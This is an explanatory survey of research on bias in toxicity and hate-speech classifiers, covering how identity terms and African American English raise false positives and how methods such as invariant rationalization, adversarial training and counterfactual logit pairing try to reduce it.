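# Debiasing and fairness methods for toxicity classifiers at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms

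## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless posts, and how the bias is measured

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text for abuse. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have used them to find hate speech, and chatbot developers now use similar models, called guardrails, to screen the inputs and outputs of generative models. Definitions of toxicity vary. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defined a toxic comment broadly, as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the discussion. Other datasets have narrower labels, such as hate speech, harassment or sexism.

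Toxicity classifiers are known to give high scores to harmless posts that contain an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") or are written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. A moderation system that uses these scores can therefore silence the people it was supposed to protect.

Much of the research on this mistake appeared at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH). *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports that the workshop began in Vancouver in 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online and had its present name by the fourth edition in 2020. It counts 205 papers in the first nine editions. The organisers scheduled the tenth for 29 October 2026 in Budapest, at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing (Calabrese, 2026, *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of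 the WOAH Workshop!*). The workshop's call for papers lists bias in detection models among its topics. The 2025 edition included a survey of remedies, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, by Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke. Earlier workshop papers tried to remove the bias during training, for instance with invariant rationalization, which pushes a model to rely on words that predict the label equally well across different parts of the data. Others used counterfactuals, copies of a text that differ only in the group they mention.

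Most of the evidence on where the bias comes from dates from 2017 to 2022 and concerns models that are now outdated, but the bias persists. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), changing only the identity term reversed one current language model's classification of 10.5% of hateful test templates, even though all four models in the study had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the same test suite.

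### How the bias gets into a classifier

The bias starts with how dataset builders search for examples. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that at most about 3% of tweets are toxic. Nearly all the posts in a random sample would be harmless, so to save labelling time, dataset builders look for abuse where they expect to find it. Some download posts that match a list of slurs or heated topics. Others label a random sample first, then use the words and user names in its toxic posts to find more. Either way, the search terms affect which topics and speakers end up in the data. In one dataset described in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), the builders started from a lexicon of thousands of hate terms, but a few terms common in African American English (AAE) were so frequent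 on Twitter that AAE ended up over-represented.

Identity terms then cluster in the abusive part of the data, because people use them as insults. Dixon and colleagues counted them in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, and if that share holds for the whole collection, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment with the word "gay" is toxic:

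P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same arithmetic for other terms gives the last column below. It is rough, since the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
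| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Training adjusts a classifier to make fewer errors on data like this. With so few harmless uses of "gay" to learn from, the easiest way to reduce errors is to raise the score whenever the word appears. This correlation is spurious because the word predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a comment toxic. As a result, early versions of the Wikipedia classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. The sentence's shortness probably raised the score further, since toxic comments tended to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

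Dixon and colleagues also tested this explanation. They added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the over-represented identity terms, and trained the model again. They trained a control model with as many random passages instead. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On artificial sentences with identity terms, the mean AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the targeted passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain is small, but the control makes it unlikely that extra data alone caused it, which supports the explanation.

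The labels are a separate problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that the more a tweet looked like African American English (AAE), the more likely crowdworkers were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one widely used dataset) or abusive (0.35 in another). Some of that could reflect real differences in what people wrote, so the researchers had separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a hint about the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. Asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers answered yes 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

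The tweets were identical, so the difference has to come from the raters. It is less clear how much of the difference reflects better understanding. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues concede that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. They also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment identifies a cause of the bias but doesn't show that the instructions would fix it.

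### Posts about a group and posts by its members

The Wikipedia findings concern classifiers that penalise posts for mentioning a group, regardless of who wrote them, while the Twitter findings concern classifiers that penalise the way members of a group write. Sap and colleagues give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers do not hear as hostile. Perspective, a public toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated it 95% toxic, against 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Neither sentence names a group, so balancing the identity terms in the training data would not correct this second error.

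The second error is also harder to study, because researchers rarely know who wrote a post. At the workshop's third edition in 2019, Davidson and colleagues used estimated dialect instead. They trained one classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They deliberately chose a simple method, logistic regression on words and short phrases, because pretrained word vectors might have added biases of their own. They tested the classifiers on tweets from a corpus of 59.2 million, in which an earlier model had linked vocabulary to census figures for the places the tweets came from. They kept users whose tweets matched one group's language at 80% or more on average, which left 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. From each set they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and compared how many tweets each classifier put into its abusive classes.

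| Training dataset | Class | Black-aligned tweets in the class | White-aligned tweets in the class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
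| Founta and others (2018) | hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others (2018) | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

All five classifiers flagged black-aligned tweets more often. The only exception was the racism class in the Waseem and Hovy classifier, which almost never predicted racism for either group (0.1% of black-aligned tweets against 0.3% of the comparison group's). Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim. The dataset by Waseem, which relied on feminist and anti-racist activists as annotators, did no better on sexism than the others, so expert labelling did not obviously solve the problem.

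Differences in vocabulary seem to explain a good part of the disparity, but not all of it. The n-word with an "-a" ending, which AAE speakers mostly use innocuously, appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. To control for this, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained this word, and then on tweets that all contained "b*tch". Most gaps shrank and some reversed. With the n-word variant, the 2017 classifier labeled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones as hate speech, which is the direction one would hope for. With "b*tch", however, the Founta classifier predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for black-aligned tweets as for white-aligned ones, a wider gap than in the original comparison.

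The audit could not determine how many of the flags were wrong. Nobody had labelled the reference tweets for abuse, so the table shows only how often tweets were flagged, and a real difference in the amount of abuse would also affect those rates. Davidson and colleagues thought such a difference was unlikely for racist hate speech, since African Americans are more often its targets than its writers, but they acknowledged that they couldn't rule it out.

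### Measuring the errors

With labelled data one can compute the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-toxic texts that a classifier labels toxic:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are toxic and 9,000 are harmless. The classifier misses 100 of the toxic posts. It also flags 100 of the 200 harmless posts that contain an identity term, and 180 of the other 8,800 harmless posts. With 380 errors, its accuracy is 96.2%, and its overall false positive rate (FPR) is 3.1%. But the FPR is 50% for harmless posts with an identity term and 2% for the rest. Even if the classifier flagged all 200 harmless posts with identity terms, accuracy would only fall to 95.2%, so someone choosing between models by accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

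Sap and colleagues found much the same with real tweets. A small neural network that they trained on the 2017 dataset classified 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones. But it called 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the non-offensive white-aligned tweets. Its overall accuracy on AAE tweets was still high because the dataset labels so few of them non-offensive. The model got nearly half of those wrong, yet its errors made up only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so the non-offensive ones can be at most about an eighth of the total. The FPR is also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. Where they wrongly marked an AAE tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is counted as right, so 46.3% may well be too low.

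For identity terms, researchers can make their own labelled data by putting different terms into fixed sentences. Dixon and colleagues filled templates such as "I am a [term]" and "I hate all [term]" to get 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They then computed a separate rate FPRₜ for each term t and added up the distances from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

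A value of zero means that the classifier handles harmless sentences equally well whichever group they mention. In *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList*, Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli (2021) used templates to check whether predictions stay the same when the term for the group changes. A classifier built on the language model BERT failed 94.0% of their tests for race, 90.8% for religion and 100% for gender and sexual orientation. But sentences like "Jane is Chinese" are much simpler than real posts, so these rates measure sensitivity to the term and are weak evidence of how often users would encounter the error.

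The FPR also depends on the score threshold a platform sets for flagging posts. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it can mislead when computed separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues constructed an example in which a model gives inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not. The model still ranks comments well within that group, with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". Pooling the groups lowers the AUC to 0.79, because harmless comments about short people then outrank toxic comments about others. A later measure, background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC, compares toxic comments from the general pool with harmless comments that mention one group. A low value points to false positives for that group.

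*Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022), a WOAH paper from Jigsaw, showed how much this matters when engineers compress a model. Large models are expensive to run, so engineers often train a small "student" on the scores that a large "teacher" gives to unlabelled text, a technique called distillation. Jigsaw's teacher was a BERT model with 235 million parameters, and its student was a simpler network with 23 million. The student learned from 28 million comments scored by the teacher, human-labelled data, and 1.7 million examples meant to reduce identity bias. The two models' AUC scores were as follows.

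| Test set | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (ordinary news comments, similar to the training data) | .969 | .974 |
| Short templates with identity terms | .994 | .993 |
| The same kind of templates with random filler text | .996 | .949 |
| Identity Swaps (harder sentences, each with 23 different terms) | .954 | .854 |
| HateCheck (diagnostic cases for hate speech models) | .831 | .664 |

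In the first two rows, the student seems to be an improvement with no drawbacks. The second row is a bias test, which the student passes, perhaps because its training included examples designed to counter this bias. Adding filler text alone brings the bias back. BPSN AUC also fell for every identity group that Chvasta and colleagues examined.

The teacher gave "I do not know many blacks" a score of .162 and the student gave it .610, so at a threshold of .5 only the student flags this harmless sentence. For "Never trust a single word said by a black", the score fell from .794 to .347, so the student missed a hateful sentence that the teacher caught. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that wrongful flags and missed abuse generally both occur because systems judge a message by its vocabulary and surface form. The two errors fit that explanation,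 and Chvasta and colleagues also suspected that their student relied more on individual words.

On Identity Swaps, another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, moved slightly the other way, from .311 to .329. Chvasta and colleagues repeated the comparison with public data and included a small network trained without a teacher's scores. It reached .774 on Identity Swaps, while two distilled networks of the same size reached .754 and .791, and the large model reached .892. Most of the loss there seems to come from using a small model, so distillation may not be the cause of the original result.

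## Removing bias during training: invariant rationalization and adversarial training

Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless text to the training data. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and limits which parts of a text the classifier can use. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in the WOAH paper *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained one network to hide words from another, so that the classifier would rely on words whose link to toxicity holds across different kinds of tweets. The false positive rate (FPR) on tweets with neutral identity terms fell by more than half. However, the model missed about twice as many of the toxic tweets with these terms, and the experiments don't show that the method's central idea caused the improvement.

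### How invariant rationalization works

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2020) introduced a method for explaining the predictions of text classifiers. A generator network reads the full text X and marks each word as kept or hidden. A predictor network must then predict the label Y from only the kept words, which are called the rationale, Z. Without further conditions, the generator would keep whichever words best predict the label in the training data, including "gay" if it is a good predictor of toxicity there.

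Chang and colleagues therefore divide the training data into environments, subsets in which a spurious feature should predict the label differently. They give a toy example with three features: a genuine cause of the label, a side effect of the label, and a feature that is only correlated with the other two. Each predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. In another environment, the cause is present in 60% of cases instead of 50%. It still predicts the label with 90% accuracy, but the side effect is now right 92.6% of the time when present and 86.7% of the time when absent, and the third feature shifts in the same way, to 91.2% and 88.3%. Only the cause has the same relationship with the label in both environments. The method looks for rationales with this property:

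H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

H(Y | Z) is the entropy of the label given the rationale, or how much uncertainty about the label remains after reading the kept words. E is the environment. The equation requires that, once the kept words are known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

To enforce this, Chang and colleagues add an environment-aware predictor, which receives both the rationale and the environment. Each predictor learns to make its own prediction error as small as possible. If Lᵢ is the error of the ordinary predictor and Lₑ that of the environment-aware one, the generator's loss in the version by Chuang and colleagues is:

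Lᵢ + L_reg + λ × max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ)

The term Lᵢ favours words that predict the label well. L_reg keeps the rationale short and in few pieces by penalising departures from a target share of kept words and switches between kept and hidden words. The last term penalises the generator whenever knowing the environment improves the prediction. In the appendix, Chuang and colleagues report a target share of 20% and a λ of 10. Training alternates between the predictors and the generator. The finished classifier is the generator plus the ordinary predictor, so it needs no environment labels when in use.

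Chuang and colleagues trained on the Founta dataset, with 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They assigned environments in two ways. The lexical version used a word list to sort tweets into those with neutral identity terms ("gay", "Muslim"), those with possibly offensive identity terms (slurs and reclaimed words such as "queer"), those with swear words, and the rest. The dialect version used a topic model to sort them into African American English (AAE), white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. All three networks were copies of RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT. One training run took about nine hours instead of two.

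### Results, and the alternative of changing the data

The word list came from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which had tested several other remedies on the same dataset. One of these, Learned-Mixin, trains the classifier together with a crude model that uses only the suspect words, then discards the crude model. This is meant to teach the classifier to use everything else in the text. Another, DataMaps-Hard, uses a trial run to find the one-third of training examples for which the model is least confident of the correct label, then trains a new model on only those examples.

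Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version of a toxic-labeled tweet as non-toxic, they changed the original's label. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 toxic-labeled AAE tweets this way. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

The table shows the results in percent, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets that the model flags. Zhou and colleagues used a larger model, RoBERTa-large, so each group of rows has its own baseline.

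| Method | F1, all tweets | FPR, neutral identity terms | FPR, possibly offensive identity terms | FPR, swear words | FPR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoBERTa-base (Chuang and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| No debiasing | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Deleting all listed words | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| Invariant rationalization, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| Invariant rationalization, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |
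| **RoBERTa-large (Zhou and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| No debiasing | 92.3 | 10.2 | 85.7 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Learned-Mixin, all listed words | 86.9 | 11.2 | 71.4 | 44.5 | – |
| DataMaps-Hard | 92.6 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 91.6 | – | – | – | 12.7 |

Invariant rationalization has the lowest false positive rate for neutral identity terms, with little loss in overall F1. Deleting the listed words more than doubled that rate. Chuang and colleagues suspect that no list can cover every word that carries the bias.

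The results were weaker for AAE, where the lexical version made the bias worse and the dialect version did about as well as DataMaps-Hard and slightly worse than relabelling. Relabelling also did best when Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on tweets from people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. Relabelling lowered these rates to 10.6% and 6.9%. DataMaps-Hard lowered them to 11.7% and 6.4%, so the ratio between the groups grew from 1.74 to 1.84 even though the FPR on AAE had fallen. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison rests on the assumption that both groups write equally toxic tweets. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using GPT-3 rewrites in practice, since the model was probably trained on little AAE.

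### More missed abuse

The model produced fewer false positives on tweets with neutral identity terms, but it must also have missed more toxic ones, which makes the gain look smaller. F1 on these tweets fell from 90.1 to 85.5 with lexical environments and to 85.9 with dialect environments, whereas fewer false positives alone would have raised it.

The approximate counts below give an estimate of how much more. The test set of Zhou and colleagues has 602 tweets with neutral identity terms, and their published rates fit a split of 293 harmless and 309 toxic tweets. Neither paper states this split, but we can combine it with the F1 scores to get the counts.

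| Method | Harmless tweets flagged (of 293) | Toxic tweets missed (of 309) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, no debiasing | 25 | 35 |
| Deleting all listed words | 54 | 35 |
| Invariant rationalization, lexical | 10 | 71 |
| Invariant rationalization, dialect | 10 | 69 |
| RoBERTa-large, no debiasing | 30 | 33 |
| DataMaps-Hard | 18 | 44 |

Invariant rationalization wrongly flagged about 15 fewer harmless tweets but missed about 35 more toxic ones. Many of the missed tweets are probably attacks on the groups the method is meant to help, though some platforms might accept that trade-off. DataMaps-Hard removed fewer false positives but left the total number of errors almost unchanged. Chuang and colleagues attribute invariant rationalization's lower F1 to chance variation in a small sample and to labelling errors. Chance seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, since both versions lost more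 than four points and the standard deviations across runs were 1.6 and 0.7.

The numbers for tweets with possibly offensive identity terms mean very little. The test set has 553 such tweets, but every published FPR is consistent with only 14 of them being harmless. For example, 85.7% is 12 of 14, and 71.4% is 10 of 14. The apparent improvement from 81.0% to 71.4% is therefore between one and two tweets per run.

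### Did the invariance constraint cause the gain?

To find out, one would train the same generator and predictor without the last term of the loss. Chang and colleagues made essentially this comparison. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of film reviews, so that the punctuation matched the rating in 90% of one half of the training data and 70% of the other. In the test data, the match was mostly reversed. A rationale model without the constraint selected the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and had an accuracy of 72%. With the constraint, the model never selected the punctuation, and its accuracy was 87%.

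Chuang and colleagues report no such run for toxicity, and their result has other plausible explanations. The generator hides most of each tweet, and when it keeps nothing, the classifier predicts "non-toxic". Both could lower the FPR even if the environments had no effect. In one printed example, a tweet threatens to beat an ex. The generator kept "beat" but hid the insult, and the model classified the tweet as non-toxic.

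The choice of checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) also favoured a low FPR. For the debiased models, Chuang and colleagues considered every checkpoint whose F1 on the development data was within 3% of the best, and chose the one with the lowest FPR. They describe this procedure only for invariant rationalization. Choosing the baseline's checkpoint the same way, with the same allowed loss in F1, might have lowered its FPR too.

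The lexical and dialect versions both reached 3.4% on neutral identity terms, which is also suspicious because the dialect version was trained without any information about identity terms. The lexical environments therefore can't have been necessary for this gain.

Lexical environments may have a more basic problem. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues took the environment from outside the text, using either a random split of the reviews or how closely the reviewer's ratings for different aspects of a beer agreed. They also suggest using the brand of beer. Chuang and colleagues computed the environment from the tweet's own words, and a constructed example (not from either paper) shows why this matters.

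Suppose 60 of 100 tweets with an identity term are toxic, and 20 of 100 tweets without one. If the generator hides every word, the ordinary predictor can use only the overall toxicity rate of 40%, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the label. The environment-aware predictor also receives the tweet's environment (whether it has an identity term), so its uncertainty is the average of the two groups' entropies, 0.846 bits. If the generator instead keeps only the identity term, the rationale reveals the environment.

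| Rationale | H(Y \| Z) | H(Y \| Z, E) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words hidden | 0.971 | 0.846 | 0.125 |
| Only the identity term kept | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 |

Keeping the term satisfies the constraint perfectly and also lowers the ordinary prediction error, while hiding it violates the constraint. In this case, the method would push the generator to keep the word it was supposed to remove.

Even so, the trained model may not have kept identity terms, because real tweets contain other clues, and a rationale made up of those could also satisfy the constraint. Chuang and colleagues don't report how often identity terms stayed in the rationale, and none of their eight printed examples contains a neutral identity term.

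The results for AAE are better evidence that the choice of environments matters. The two versions differed only in their environments, and the FPR was 14.0% with dialect environments and 19.6% with lexical ones, a gap several times the standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0. The topic model also relies on the text, but signs of dialect are spread over many words, so perhaps a short rationale reveals less about the environment.

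Even a perfect version of the method would have trouble with biased labels, because it assumes that the genuine reasons for a label work the same way in every environment. This assumption fails if annotators judge the same remark more harshly when it is in AAE, as Sap and colleagues found. That could be one reason relabelling did slightly better.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also tries to keep group information out of the classifier's decision, but it works on the model's internal representation instead of hiding words. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied it to AAE. The paper appeared at SocialNLP, a separate workshop on language processing for social media.

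Their model has three parts. An encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts toxicity from those numbers, and an adversary predicts from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. Xia and colleagues first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. Then they alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the encoder and classifier on this loss:

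α × (toxicity error) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's output from 0.5)

In many versions of adversarial training, the encoder receives the adversary's loss with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the adversary wrong. Xia and colleagues instead pushed the adversary's output towards 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. They set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on removing dialect information. For both the baseline and the adversarial model, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest FPR on validation data, so this comparison is fairer than the one for invariant rationalization.

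The results depended on the training data. The table gives the share of harmless AAE tweets that the models labelled abusive or offensive. Xia and colleagues assumed that all 20,000 tweets in the separate AAE corpus were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Separate AAE corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
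| Davidson (2017) | AAE tweets from the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson (2017) | Separate AAE corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the Founta data, accuracy over all tweets fell only from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the Davidson data, the method failed to lower the FPR. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left just 49 harmless ones on which the method could show an improvement. But this can't explain why the FPR didn't fall on the separate corpus of 20,000 tweets either. The training data seem a more likely cause, because a model has little chance to learn what harmless AAE looks like if nearly every AAE example is labeled toxic. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech* (2025) similarly reports that the success of such techniques across dialects depends heavily on how the training dataset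 was built.

The adversary also didn't remove dialect completely. Its accuracy at recognising AAE fell by only about 6 to 10 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. Toxicity detection became much worse with longer training. Using several adversaries hid more of the dialect but didn't reliably lower the FPR.

### Debiasing word embeddings

Researchers can also try to reduce bias before training the classifier on labelled text. Older classifiers represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, learned from a large collection of text. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (WOAH 2025), Sun, Kim and colleagues tested whether removing stereotypes from embeddings makes hate speech detection fairer. Hard debiasing finds the directions in which the embeddings of words such as "he" and "she" differ and removes them from the embeddings of neutral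 words such as "nurse", while soft debiasing only shrinks them.

Sun and colleagues applied both methods to word2vec, FastText and GloVe embeddings and trained a small neural network on each. They kept the embeddings fixed during training so that the network couldn't relearn the bias. One dataset had 83,077 tweets labeled with the author's gender and race, and another had 44,671 posts labeled with the group each post targeted.

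Debiasing changed the embeddings a lot but hardly improved the classifiers. In FastText, a measure of stereotyped gender analogies (0 means no stereotype) fell from 0.532 to about 0.220 with either method. Classifiers using soft-debiased FastText were somewhat more likely to produce false positives for women relative to men, though the effect was not significant (p = 0.07). With word2vec, both methods significantly increased the chance of missing hate against women relative to hate against men (p = 0.041 and 0.042). No other effect on missed hate was significant, and F1 never changed by more than 0.023. With this many comparisons, a couple of p-values just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that debiasing harms women, but there is no good evidence that it helps them.

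*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) sorts twelve kinds of remedy by whether they act on the text, the sample of examples, the model, or information about the wider system. It classes adversarial training and embedding debiasing as model-oriented, and relabelling as sample-oriented. The review doesn't cover invariant rationalization. That method would probably count as model-oriented too, although it hides words, as some text-oriented methods do.

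By their count, half of the twelve methods, including adversarial training, require the protected attribute, such as race. Datasets rarely record it. Xia and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues estimated dialect with the same topic model, so its errors affect both the training and the measured false positive rate.

Chuang and colleagues expected combining their method with relabelling to reduce the bias further, but didn't try it. Fillies and colleagues caution that remedies can cancel each other out. For example, if one adds gender-swapped copies of the training texts and then replaces every gendered word with a neutral placeholder, each copy becomes identical to its original.

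## Counterfactual text for training and testing classifiers

Unlike invariant rationalization and adversarial training, counterfactual methods compare two versions of a text that differ only in the group mentioned, to see whether the classifier's score changes. Researchers use such pairs both to train classifiers and to test them. Swapping the words is easy, but it is often unclear whether the two versions should get the same score.

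### Equal scores for swapped identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a small neural network on Wikipedia comments. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They proposed a standard that this classifier fails, counterfactual token fairness (CTF). Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, between 0 and 1, and let x′ be a copy of x with one identity term swapped for another. The classifier meets the standard if, for some small tolerance ε,

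|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every such copy x′

To measure how far a classifier falls short, Garg and colleagues averaged the gap |f(x) − f(x′)| over all copies and texts. A later version of CTF adds up the differences between raw scores, or logits, which the classifier converts into scores between 0 and 1:

CTF = Σₓ Σₓ′ |g(x) − g(x′)|, where g(x) = ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))]

A lower value is fairer in both versions, but a gap that is large in one can be small in the other. Scores of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by 2.3 in logits, while scores of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.8, even though only the second pair falls on either side of a 0.5 threshold.

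Counterfactual logit pairing puts the same difference into the training loss:

Σₓ [J(f(x), y) + λ × mean over x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)|]

J is the ordinary error for a text with label y, and λ sets how heavily training penalises unequal scores. Garg and colleagues compared this penalty with two simpler methods. Blindness replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, and augmentation adds the swapped copies to the training data with the original's label. Garg and colleagues used 35 identity terms in training and held out another 12 to test whether the effect extended to new terms. The table gives the average gap on comments from a different forum and the scores for the two example sentences.

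| Method | Gap, harmless comments | Gap, harmless comments, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

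AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all methods. Blindness had a counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap of zero, but it flagged both harmless sentences at a threshold of 0.5. The CTF gap only measures whether scores are equal, so it needs to be read alongside the false positive rate. Logit pairing classified both sentences correctly, but it helped little with terms missing from its list.

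The model with λ = 5 also missed more abuse. Among toxic comments with identity terms, it missed 83 that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. Garg and colleagues attribute much of this loss to asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs that deserve different labels, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". But one of them checked the 83 comments and found that only 27 had an asymmetric counterfactual, so this explains about a third of the loss.

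They also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, but the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. Training had made the network's internal representations of the identity terms nearly the same, so the network could no longer distinguish the groups in toxic comments either.

### Using GPT-2 to choose the swaps

In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (WOAH 2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues tried to automatically exclude asymmetric pairs, in which swapping the social group changes the meaning of the post. In one example, a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "women" does not, so only the first swap should leave the classifier's score unchanged.

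To tell such swaps apart, they used GPT-2, an early language model that estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of a whole sentence:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

They replaced the identity term in each post with others from a list of 77 and kept a copy only if GPT-2 assigned it at least as high a probability as the original. They applied logit pairing, which trains the classifier to score a post and its copies similarly, only to the copies they kept. The filter relies on GPT-2's bias. A stereotype about Muslims should become less likely when the sentence names another group, so the filter drops that copy and the classifier remains free to score the two versions differently.

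Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues checked the filter on posts from Gab, a far-right social network. They took 500 posts for which GPT-2 gave the original term the highest likelihood, and blanked out the term. Annotators picked the original term from four options 74.9% of the time, so these posts seem specific to their targets. In a second test, closer to the filter's actual task, annotators saw a post with two possible swaps and chose the one that better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. Their choices matched the model's in 63.1% of 250 cases, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators were the researchers themselves, so even this modest agreement isn't independent evidence.

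One likely reason is that sentence likelihood also depends on how common a word is. A common identity term can pass the filter in a sentence where it makes little sense, while an equivalent but rarer term fails.

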